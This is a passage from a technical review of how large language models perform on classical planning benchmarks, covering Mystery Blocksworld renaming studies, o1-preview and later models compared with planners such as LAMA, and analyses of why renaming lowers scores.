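| examples of building a single tower | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the general recipe, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the tower-building prompt. These results don't support their claim that only the most specific prompt came close to GPT-4's gain of more than 55 percentage points.

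Two other results support their case better, because they show that the examples helped mainly on problems that closely resembled them. When they tested each prompt on the whole range of problems it was meant for, the recipe gave no meaningful improvement on Blocksworld in general, where a model also has to take towers apart. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew beyond those in the examples, although the procedure is the same for twenty blocks as for three.

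The researchers took this as evidence that the models imitated the examples without learning the procedure. Small errors that add up over a long plan would produce a similar decline, so the researchers used arithmetic to try to rule that out. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, made no mistakes on any of the 118 possible one-step calculations with single digits, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed on long expressions built from the same steps. This doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model that gets every one-step calculation right can still lose its place or miscopy a number partway through a long expression.

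### o1-preview on the same instances

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues had their first results within about a week, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* followed in October with more domains. Without being shown a solved example, o1-preview found valid plans for 587 of 600 ordinary instances (97.8%), 317 of 600 with misleading words (52.8%), and 224 of 600 with random strings (37.3%). o1-mini solved 340 ordinary instances and 115 with misleading words.

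The prompts for Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have been trained on them. The researchers generated new random strings to guard against this. The lower score on the new version is consistent with contamination, but GPT-4 had also done worse with random strings than with misleading words, and a sixteen-character string may be harder to handle than a word. Even so, o1-preview solved 224 problems in which no action or fact had a meaningful name, while GPT-4 had solved none without an example.

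The random-string prompts were probably written in English, not PDDL. The paper's main text describes them as PDDL, but the prompt in the appendix gives the rules in English sentences, and *LLMs and Planning*, the page that accompanies the group's code, also lists the prompts as English.

A solved example raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 1 to 26 but lowered o1-preview's from 317 to 247. Renaming also lowered o1-preview's score in Logistics, from 94% to 52%, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

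### Larger, harder and impossible problems

The near-perfect score on ordinary Blocksworld held only for small problems. The researchers also gave o1-preview 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions. It solved 26, most of which needed fewer than 28 actions. Reported scores of 23.63% and 23.65% both refer to this result.

One of its answers, which Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, follows the familiar recipe but fails because of one lapse in keeping track of the blocks. Six blocks stand in a single tower, from top to bottom D, B, F, E, C and A, and the goal is to rearrange them in the order D, B, C, A, F, E. The first three actions put D on the table and lift B. The fourth stacks B on C, which is illegal because E and F are still on top of C. The next two put D back on B, but the rest of the plan treats both blocks as if they were on the table. Putting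 B on the table in the fourth action and omitting the fifth and sixth would leave a valid plan of 20 actions.

The larger problems in this test differed from the original 600 in format as well as size. They were written in PDDL rather than English, and GPT-4, at least, had done worse with PDDL. The amount of hidden reasoning o1-preview produced also levelled off on harder problems. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which could have lowered the scores on long plans.

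In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-preview also solved seven of 55 Sokoban instances (12.7%). The sample was small, but the low score fits Sokoban's much higher computational complexity.

The researchers also made 100 unsolvable instances by adding an impossible requirement to the goals of ordinary Blocksworld problems. One goal required block C to be on D and D to be on C at the same time. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of the instances as unsolvable. For another 19%, it returned an empty plan or just a dot, which the researchers counted as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. For the remaining 54%, it gave a full but invalid plan.

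o1-preview sometimes generated a justification for such a plan. One justification counted a goal fact as achieved because it had been true earlier in the plan. Another treated A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. When random strings replaced the ordinary names, o1-preview correctly labelled only 16% of the unsolvable instances and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones as unsolvable, an error it never made with the ordinary names. Earlier models had avoided this error only because they almost never labelled any instance unsolvable.

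### Time, cost and the group's conclusions

The planner Fast Downward solved every one of the same small problems and was, on average, at least 150 times as fast as o1-preview. The model took an average of 40 seconds for an ordinary instance, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues report an average of 0.265 seconds for Fast Downward on a personal computer, while *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports 0.12 seconds.

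A hundred instances cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from reasoning that OpenAI charged for but did not show. The researchers had spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models by the time of their first paper, and more than $4,000 by October, after further experiments.

They had described ordinary language models as systems for approximate retrieval, and they thought o1 might be the first to do something closer to approximate reasoning. They called its results a large advance, but neither general nor robust. The scores support that verdict for o1-preview as of September 2024, since it solved hundreds of renamed problems that every earlier model had failed, but failed on most of the larger ones. The scores are weaker evidence about reasoning models as a class, because the test included only o1-preview and o1-mini, and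 OpenAI hid their reasoning traces.

The final version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on cost. It argues that accuracy alone is a misleading measure when answers are slow and their price is unpredictable, and that other ways of spending the same money on a model's answers can do just as well. It also adds DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. According to *LLMs and Planning*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.6% on the 110 larger problems, which need longer plans, more than twice o1-preview's score. It did worse than o1-preview on renamed problems, scoring 43.3% with misleading words and 25.8% with random strings.

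## Frontier models against planners on new problems

PlanBench is too easy for comparing language models with planners, because Fast Downward solves all of its small Blocksworld instances and the best models of 2026 solve nearly all of them. A fair comparison needs several domains, and instances hard enough that planners fail on some.

### The gap in early 2025

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared the planner Fast Downward with nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025. They used 93 problems in five domains from past planning competitions and gave Fast Downward ten minutes for each. The models received the PDDL files and had to return a strategy outline and a list of actions, with a reason for each. Fast Downward solved 91 problems (97.85%). The best two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, solved 59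 each (63.4%).

The results differ sharply between domains, which the averages don't show. The second column below gives the average length of Fast Downward's plans, and the others give the share of problems solved.

| Domain | Planner's plan length | Fast Downward | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 10.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks | 26.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
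| Satellite | 40.0 | 100% | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Tidybot (tidying a house) | 39.5 | 89.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 98.7 | 100% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, solved every Elevator problem. Goebel and Zips suspect that the models had met this domain in training, which is possible, since the problems date from 2000. Or the problems may have been easy, since the plans were only about ten actions long. But plan length doesn't explain everything, because the models almost always failed in Tidybot, where plans were no longer than in Satellite. In Tidybot, objects block one another and the robot's gripper has a short reach.

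Goebel and Zips also measured how much of each plan a robot could carry out before reaching an illegal action. The share was 73.4% for o1 and 51.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. o1's share is slightly inflated because it sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution and returned no plan, so it had fewer actions to get wrong.

### Eight domains and 360 new instances

Corrêa and colleagues ran a harder test. They published the first version of their paper in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, then revised it in 2026 with a new title, newer models and stronger planners. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, with sizes similar to those in the competition.

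| Domain | Task | Largest instance | LAMA's longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 actions |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images and send the data | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
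| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 212 |

The largest instance in a domain may be one that no system solved. LAMA's longest Spanner plan had 21 actions because LAMA failed on all the big Spanner instances. The models did write several valid plans of more than 500 actions.

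Because the instances were new, the models were unlikely to have seen the answers, but the domains were public. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made a second version of every instance, replacing the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings. Models had one attempt at each version, without tools, and planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. LAMA ran only its first search, which stops as soon as it finds a plan.

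### The totals

The table gives coverage out of 360. Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition, and DecStar won the agile track, which rewards finding a plan quickly.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
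| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The test used OpenAI's April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and August 2025 version of GPT-5. GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model, solved 20 instances, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved ten times as many. When the names changed, GPT-4.1 solved none, much as GPT-4 had failed on Mystery Blocksworld.

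Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary instances than any other system, 11 more than the best planner. On the renamed instances, it solved three fewer than Scorpion Maidu but more than DecStar and LAMA. Both margins are small, so it is more accurate to describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as level with the best planners than as better or worse. GPT-5 matched only LAMA, and only on the ordinary instances.

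### Domain by domain

The first version of the study gives the following scores out of 45. The second number in each pair is the score after renaming.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |
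| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |

GPT-5 solved 205 instances in total and LAMA solved 204, but they solved the same number only in Floortile. GPT-5 solved 50 more than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack combined, and 49 fewer across the other domains. Without Spanner, the totals would be 160 for GPT-5 and 189 for LAMA. A different choice of eight domains could easily have put either system clearly ahead.

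Even in Floortile, where GPT-5 and LAMA tied, they solved different sets of instances. GPT-5 solved three that LAMA could not, so LAMA must have solved three that GPT-5 could not. Running both would therefore produce plans for more instances than running either alone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's small overall loss after renaming also combines larger gains and losses. Its score rose by a total of 23 across Spanner, Blocksworld, Transport and Rovers, and fell by a total of 32 across the other four domains. There is no obvious reason why random strings would help a model plan, and the model had only one attempt at each instance, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. GPT-5's losses were much more even, at between four and nine instances in every domain.

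### Why Spanner misleads planners

In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each can tighten only one nut. If the worker leaves a needed spanner behind, the goal can't be achieved. The solution is to pick up every spanner. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) gives a short program that does this and proves that it works for any solvable instance, whatever the corridor length or arrangement of spanners.

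LAMA nevertheless solved only 15 of the 45 instances. It relies partly on the FF heuristic, which uses the delete relaxation. In that simplified problem, a used spanner remains usable, so one is enough for all the nuts.

Suppose the worker stands beside three spanners, one step from a gate with three loose nuts. The heuristic h_add, which uses the same relaxation, gives these values:

| Situation | h_add | Actions really needed |
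|---|---|---|
| start | 9 | 7 |
| after picking up one spanner | 6 | 6 |
| after picking up a second spanner | 6 | 5 |
| after walking to the gate with only one spanner | 3 | impossible |

Once the worker holds one spanner, picking up another doesn't improve the estimate, while walking to the gate halves it. A planner that follows the lowest estimate therefore sends the worker into the dead end. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) points out that the FF heuristic reports a dead end only if the simplified problem has no solution. At the gate the simplified problem still has a solution, so the planner can't detect its mistake until the worker has used up the one spanner and the estimate becomes infinite.

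The planner then has to go back and try something else. With 20 spanners and 20 nuts, the worker can take or leave each spanner, which gives about a million combinations, and only one of them reaches the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), an earlier study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, a planner with the FF heuristic solved 30 of 90 Spanner instances, the same number as blind search, which has no estimate to guide it.

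A planner can avoid this trap by counting spanners. *LeanPlan* (2026), a system in which a language model writes heuristics for a planner, counts the usable spanners that the worker is carrying or can still reach. If there are fewer of these than loose nuts, the planner abandons that branch. When the worker is at the gate with one spanner, the count is one and three nuts are loose, so the planner would backtrack immediately.

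GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner instances. It had to notice that each nut uses up a spanner, or already know the domain, and then keep an accurate list of what to collect, but it did not have to search. The result shows an advantage over LAMA, whose heuristic is wrong for this domain, but other planners do better here than LAMA. On the 90 Spanner instances of a related leaderboard, LAMA solved 30, while Fast Downward Stone Soup, which combines several search methods, solved 64.

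Childsnack may contain a similar trap. Gluten-free ingredients are scarce, and a planner that uses them for a child who could eat anything may have none left for a child with an allergy. A person would serve the children with allergies first, and so could a model that knows what an allergy is. The meaning of the words can't fully explain GPT-5's performance, though, because it still solved 33 of the renamed instances, compared with LAMA's 18.

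### Complexity class is a poor predictor

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, but Blocksworld, Rovers, Miconic, Transport, Childsnack and Spanner each have a simple procedure that finds a valid plan in polynomial time whenever one exists. If complexity class determined the results, the models should do well in all six and worst in Sokoban.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all came closer to the planner LAMA in Sokoban than in Rovers, even though Sokoban has far higher worst-case complexity. GPT-5 solved 15 Sokoban instances and 14 Rovers instances, but these counts depend on how large the instances were in each domain, so it is fairer to compare each model with LAMA on the same instances. GPT-5 solved 71% as many instances as LAMA in Sokoban but only 41% as many in Rovers. The figures were 43% and 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 48% and 26% for DeepSeek-R1.

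The results depend more on how well the planner's heuristic suits the domain. Miconic has no dead ends, since picking up one passenger never prevents the lift from delivering another. LAMA's heuristic works well there, and the planner took the lead by solving all 45 instances. It lost in Spanner, where its heuristic works poorly.

The models seem to struggle instead with tracking many facts over long plans. In Rovers, the instance file lists the routes each vehicle can travel, what it can see from each point and which instruments it carries. Each step is simple, but the model has to find the right facts in this long list and keep the state correct over hundreds of actions. Miconic also needs very long plans. Corrêa and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and it fits Transport less well, because LAMA won there with plans of at most 212 actions.

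### Recognising a domain without its names

Replacing the names in a domain with random strings does not change the form of its rules. Someone who knows Blocksworld could still recognize it from its four actions, which form two pairs of an action and its reverse, and from the fact that the hand is empty, which is the only fact that involves no objects and which every action makes true or false.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight renamed domains in this way. This is a problem for the whole method, because a model that recognises a domain can still use its memory of it.

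If that were how Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score, renaming should have cost it much more in the four domains it did not recognise. Each group contains 180 instances:

| Domains | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| four recognised | 104 | 97 | 7 (6.7%) |
| four not recognised | 141 | 134 | 7 (5.0%) |

The model lost seven instances in each group. In the domains it did not recognise, it still solved 134 of 180 instances without meaningful names. Remembering the particular domain therefore does not seem to have protected its score, and these 134 plans are some of the best evidence that a model can plan from the stated rules.

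One weakness in the evidence is that a model may recognise a domain without mentioning it. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface shows only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so the visible text could omit a remark about the domain. The groups are also small and were not matched for difficulty, and chance could hide a difference of a few instances between their losses.

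Even a model that recognized the domain had to do more than recall an answer, because the instances were new. It had to work out which random string stood for which action, adapt a general method to the objects in each instance and get every step right. Identifying the domain from its rules is also a kind of reasoning about structure.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating the drops after renaming as confirmation that recent progress comes from knowledge of the world and not from symbolic search. DeepSeek-R1's results give some support to this interpretation, since it fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld, the most familiar domain. But the interpretation is hard to apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94% of its coverage.

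### What the plans cost

LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, at least 125 times as much. OpenAI and Google don't publish what hardware GPT-5 and Gemini run on. The researchers conclude that language models are still orders of magnitude less efficient than planners.

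The experiments in the first version were still inexpensive, at $100.47 for GPT-5 and $9.13 for DeepSeek-R1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on Google's free tier. If those sums cover both copies of all 360 instances, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per attempt and 28 cents per valid plan. DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer instances but cost less than 4 cents per valid plan. A year earlier, o1-preview had cost 42 cents per attempt on problems with at most five blocks.

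GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten. DeepSeek-R1 took longer than half an hour on a handful of renamed instances and got all of them wrong. Renaming barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage but increased its computation, because the model wrote substantially more reasoning text for the renamed instances it solved than for the ordinary ones.

A cheaper way to use the same models is to have them write heuristics for a planner. In their study of heuristics, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked a language model for programs that estimate the distance to the goal in a given domain. They collected 25 candidates per domain, kept the one that did best on training problems and ran it in Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python. The planner can then solve any number of instances in that domain without calling the model again. According to the *leaderboard*, which covers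 the same eight domains with 90 instances each, heuristics written by GPT-5 solved 450 of 720 instances, compared with 448 for Fast Downward Stone Soup and 396 for LAMA.

That is 62.5% coverage, compared with 57% when GPT-5 wrote the plans itself, although the instances were not the same. In the abstract of a talk for ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp wrote that the latest models beat the strongest planners in several domains, but that using a model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice".

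### One attempt, and any valid plan

A single attempt per instance can understate what a model can do. If a model finds a valid plan half the time, three independent attempts, with a checker to reject the failures, would produce a valid plan in seven cases out of eight. Planners already have a similar advantage, since they can abandon thousands of branches within their 30 minutes. A reasoning model can revise its plan in its trace, but it has no outside check when it does so.

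With only one attempt per instance, the size of the random variation is also unknown. The revised study lists a temperature of 0.1 for most models, which makes answers vary little from run to run, but GPT-5 accepts only 1.0. Repeated runs would be needed to tell how often Gemini 3.1 Pro would keep its lead of 11 instances over Scorpion Maidu.

The contest was also purely satisficing, so the scores don't show how well the models find shortest plans.

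Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find shortest plans in Blocksworld. On one set of 33 increasingly large problems, the model found a shortest plan for 16, including a plan of 536 actions. The planner LAMA solved seven, six of them with a shortest plan. Another planner, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none. When the researchers restated the problems as operations on a graph, with nodes in place of blocks, Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for 14.

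These results are limited evidence about planners. The planners had 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The goals were also unusually simple. Each starting tower contained at most one block named in the goal, so a planner only had to remove the blocks above each of these and stack them in order. That procedure always gives a shortest plan here, and the deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld hard can't occur.

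In another set, each tower contained two goal blocks, and the shortest plan had to alternate between towers. Gemini 3 Pro produced valid plans for 18 of 50 problems, but only five were as short as possible, and most of the others were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. On the problems with eight and ten towers, LAMA found shortest plans and Gemini 3 Pro did not. These results contradict Bohnet and colleagues' own statement that LAMA's plans were consistently less efficient wherever it found any. On larger problems, LAMA's plans became much longer than the model's, and beyond 20 towers LAMA found none within the one-minute limit.

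### Models from later in 2026

The newest model that Corrêa and colleagues compared was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models have done far better than it on another kind of planning test. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial relations such as knots, order and enclosure, with some problems that require an answer and others that require a plan. On the planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%.

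These problems are not written in PDDL, so the scores don't predict how GPT-6 Astra would do against Scorpion Maidu. They do show that a high score in one format doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best planners on eight competition domains but failed more than 95% of the planning problems in *MindTopo*. Every model tested there did worse at planning than at answering questions, but the gap was much narrower for the newest ones. GPT-6 Astra's planning score was 84% of its score on the questions, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

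## What a drop after renaming shows

The Arizona State group took the fall in scores on Mystery Blocksworld as evidence that language models were matching patterns. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Renaming the facts and actions of a domain leaves the planning problem unchanged.
2. A system that reasons from the rules would therefore do equally well under any names.
3. Language models do worse when the names change.
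4. So language models match patterns and do not reason from the rules.

Renaming changes the text a language model receives, even though the problem stays the same for a planner. What a drop in performance shows depends on its cause. The new words may mislead the model or be harder for it to tell apart. Its reasoning may grow past its output limit. Or the model may reason from the rules but use familiar names as an aid.

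### Renaming the same instances step by step

A fair test gives a model the same instances with the names changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld instances and, in five steps, replaced a growing share of the fact and action names with meaningless ones. They gave the PDDL files to Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary open-weight language model from 2024, and used a program to simulate each plan it returned.

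| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| all | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The model solved 11 fewer instances in the last row than in the first, and the two intervals overlap slightly. Every row uses the same 40 instances, so counting those the model solved only under the ordinary names would be a sharper test than comparing intervals.

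The choice of instances can affect a model's score more than renaming does. In a separate comparison, again with 40 instances per domain, the same model solved 30% in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld. Its two scores on ordinary Blocksworld, 67.5% and 30%, differ by more than its score fell after renaming in the step-by-step test. Debnath and colleagues generated the second comparison's ordinary and Mystery instances independently, so one set may have been harder.

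They also tested h_add as an estimate of difficulty. Across three domains, it ranked instances in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plans, with an average rank correlation of 0.931, where 1 means identical order. Ranking instances by their number of objects gave 0.657. For each action, their version of h_add counts only the precondition it estimates is hardest to achieve, whereas the usual formula adds up the estimates for all preconditions. The instances were also small, with shortest plans of at most 12 actions. They did not test whether h_add predicts which instances the model solves. But h_add has the same value in every row of the table, so the difficulty it measures can't explain the drop.

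Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the vocabulary. Their design rules out a change in the problem itself as the cause, but it doesn't show how the vocabulary matters. A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, and a meaningless name usually takes more of them than a common word. Qwen 2.5-72B could write at most 2,048 tokens, so longer names left it less room to reason. It failed by producing malformed or illegal actions, never by refusing. A model would make such errors whether it followed the rules but lost track of the symbols or had never followed the rules.

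### Reasoners that make mistakes

The second premise holds only for a system that makes no mistakes. Someone who understands Blocksworld perfectly may still slip more often when `stack` becomes `j4gv801gnu2it0yj`, and a small drop in accuracy per step can cause many more failures on a long task. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. It would therefore complete 100 steps in 90% of attempts at 99.9% accuracy per step, but in only 37% at 99%. Nine extra slips per thousand steps would cut its score by more than half, even though it reasons the same way in both cases. Real models can notice and correct some of their slips, so the effect would usually be smaller.

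In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) measured this kind of tracking without requiring any planning. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language, along with a list of moves to apply, and asked for the resulting state. The table shows how often each model got every fact about the state right after five moves.

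| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| placeholders (`term1`, `term2`) | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| unrelated dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Renaming lowered all four models' scores on a task that only requires applying rules. A drop on a planning test may therefore come from errors in applying the rules rather than in searching for a plan. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between scores with original names and with placeholders grew from 8.9 percentage points after one move to 18.1 after ten, as it would if small errors accumulated.

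Renaming with dictionary words hurt every model's performance the most. Random strings hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama the least, while the other two models did very slightly better with placeholders than with random strings. When Świechowski and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct fact, random strings were the least harmful renaming for all four models. They suggest that ordinary words have meanings that conflict with the rules and that placeholders such as `term1` and `term2` look too much alike, problems that random strings avoid.

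On PlanBench the order was reversed, and random strings hurt GPT-4 and o1-preview more than misleading words did. The PlanBench strings are sixteen characters long and those in the game study are five to eight, so length may explain some of the difference. The models and tasks also differ, and neither result shows which kind of renaming hurts models more in general.

In the game `farmers`, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows an item should lose any goods of a different type, but the written rules omit both restrictions. The two Gemini models applied them anyway and so gave wrong states. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it identified the omission. The model could evidently read the rules correctly, but it also used its knowledge of farming and trade to fill them in. Such a model would lose some accuracy if the game's terms were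 renamed, even though it does more than match patterns.

### Twenty sets of names for one domain

Most renaming studies use one or two sets of replacement names. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tried 20 on the same domain in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They mainly studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that the Qwen team released in March 2025, and all their instances had four blocks. The model solved 96% of them under the ordinary names. Ten of the 20 renamings appear below.

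| Theme | `pick-up`, `put-down`, `stack`, `unstack` become | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| reversible operations | open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| handling objects | release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| court proceedings | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| cooking | chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| nonsense words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
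| original Mystery names | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| mystical terms | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| dark mystical terms | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues give the range across renamings, excluding random strings, as 5% to 47%, although their full results list one set at 48%. Testing only the gardening words would have shown a drop of 91 points, while testing only the first mystical set would have shown a drop of 49. The logic was identical, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which words the researcher chooses.

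They think a set of words is most harmful when it forms a coherent picture, because the model then has more trouble ignoring the words' usual meanings. The gardening and court words fit this explanation. So does the set for handling objects, whose names mean nearly the opposite of what the actions do. Picking up a block is called `release`, and stacking one block on another is called `separate`. But cooking is also a coherent theme, and the model did about as well with it as with nonsense.

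Misleading meanings can't account for the whole drop. When meaningless words like `flixate` and `grample` replaced the usual names, QwQ-32B still solved only 29% of the instances, 67 points below its score with the original ones. Most of that drop must come from losing the familiar names or from the difficulty of handling unfamiliar ones.

Trace length is another possible cause of the drop. The average trace grew from 3,633 tokens on the ordinary problems to 16,186 under the original Mystery names. A model will write more if it has to work out what `succumb` does before it can plan. The researchers stopped the model at 24,576 tokens, so an attempt that needed more could not succeed. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how many failures were unfinished attempts.

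### When a small drop proves little

Of the renamed versions, QwQ-32B scored highest on the one with random strings because it recognised the problem. In its traces, which were only about 2,000 tokens long, the model named Blocksworld and translated each string into the matching action. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that some version of the renamed domain was in the model's training data. Its 65% on random strings is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning from unfamiliar rules than its 29% on nonsense words. Recognition doesn't always explain a small drop, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as few instances in the renamed domains it did not recognise as in those it did.

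Training on renamed problems can eliminate the drop without making a model a general planner. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems and plans from ten competition domains. They trained one copy on the original names. For another, they gradually replaced all the names with symbols such as `a_0` and `p_3`, reassigning the symbols for each problem so the model couldn't learn that a particular one always meant `stack`.

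On new Blocksworld instances, the copy trained on symbols solved 100% of the renamed versions, while the other copy solved 90% of the ordinary ones. Both copies scored 0% on 500 instances from two domains they had not trained on, even though the first copy should be an excellent reasoner by the renaming argument. Their plans in those domains mostly had correct syntax and broke few preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned to solve Blocksworld under any symbols, but this skill did not transfer to domains with different rules.

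The same study shows that changes unrelated to vocabulary can also sharply lower a score. Belcamino and colleagues trained a third copy on plans without step numbers and brackets, and it scored 4% on Blocksworld. They then took a copy trained briefly in this format and trained it further, using VAL to reward valid plans. That copy solved 92% in the same format. A model of this size can therefore solve the problems in this format, so the 4% measured how well one kind of training worked with one notation.

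Renaming lowered the average score across all ten domains from 82.9% to 71.4%, and the score in a maintenance-scheduling domain from 98% to 0%. The researchers note that their renaming removed both the meaning of the names and their consistent use across instances, so they can't tell which loss mattered more. They also ran each version only once, on a very small model, so the results show what is possible but not how larger models behave.

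### How QwQ-32B's representations changed

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the internal representations of QwQ-32B to see what the model does with a strange word, which scores can't show. A language model represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers that it revises in each layer. The vector depends on the preceding text, so `attack` can have one vector early in a trace and a different one several thousand tokens later, after the model has inferred what `attack` does in this problem.

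The researchers sampled each trace every 200 tokens. At each point, they found the recent mentions of an action. They averaged the vectors of the tokens that spell each mention, and then averaged over all the mentions in a batch of traces. They did this for all four actions under each set of names, and then removed what the four had in common:

centred vector of an action = its average vector − the mean of the four actions' average vectors

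The centred vector for `attack` still contains whatever distinguishes picking up a block from the other three actions, plus whatever is specific to the word "attack". To remove the word-specific part, they averaged the centred vectors for picking up across all the renamings except the random strings. The same action is called `plant`, `summon` or `prosecute` in other renamings, so the average gives a name-free vector for the action. They left out the random strings because the model had recognised the domain behind them.

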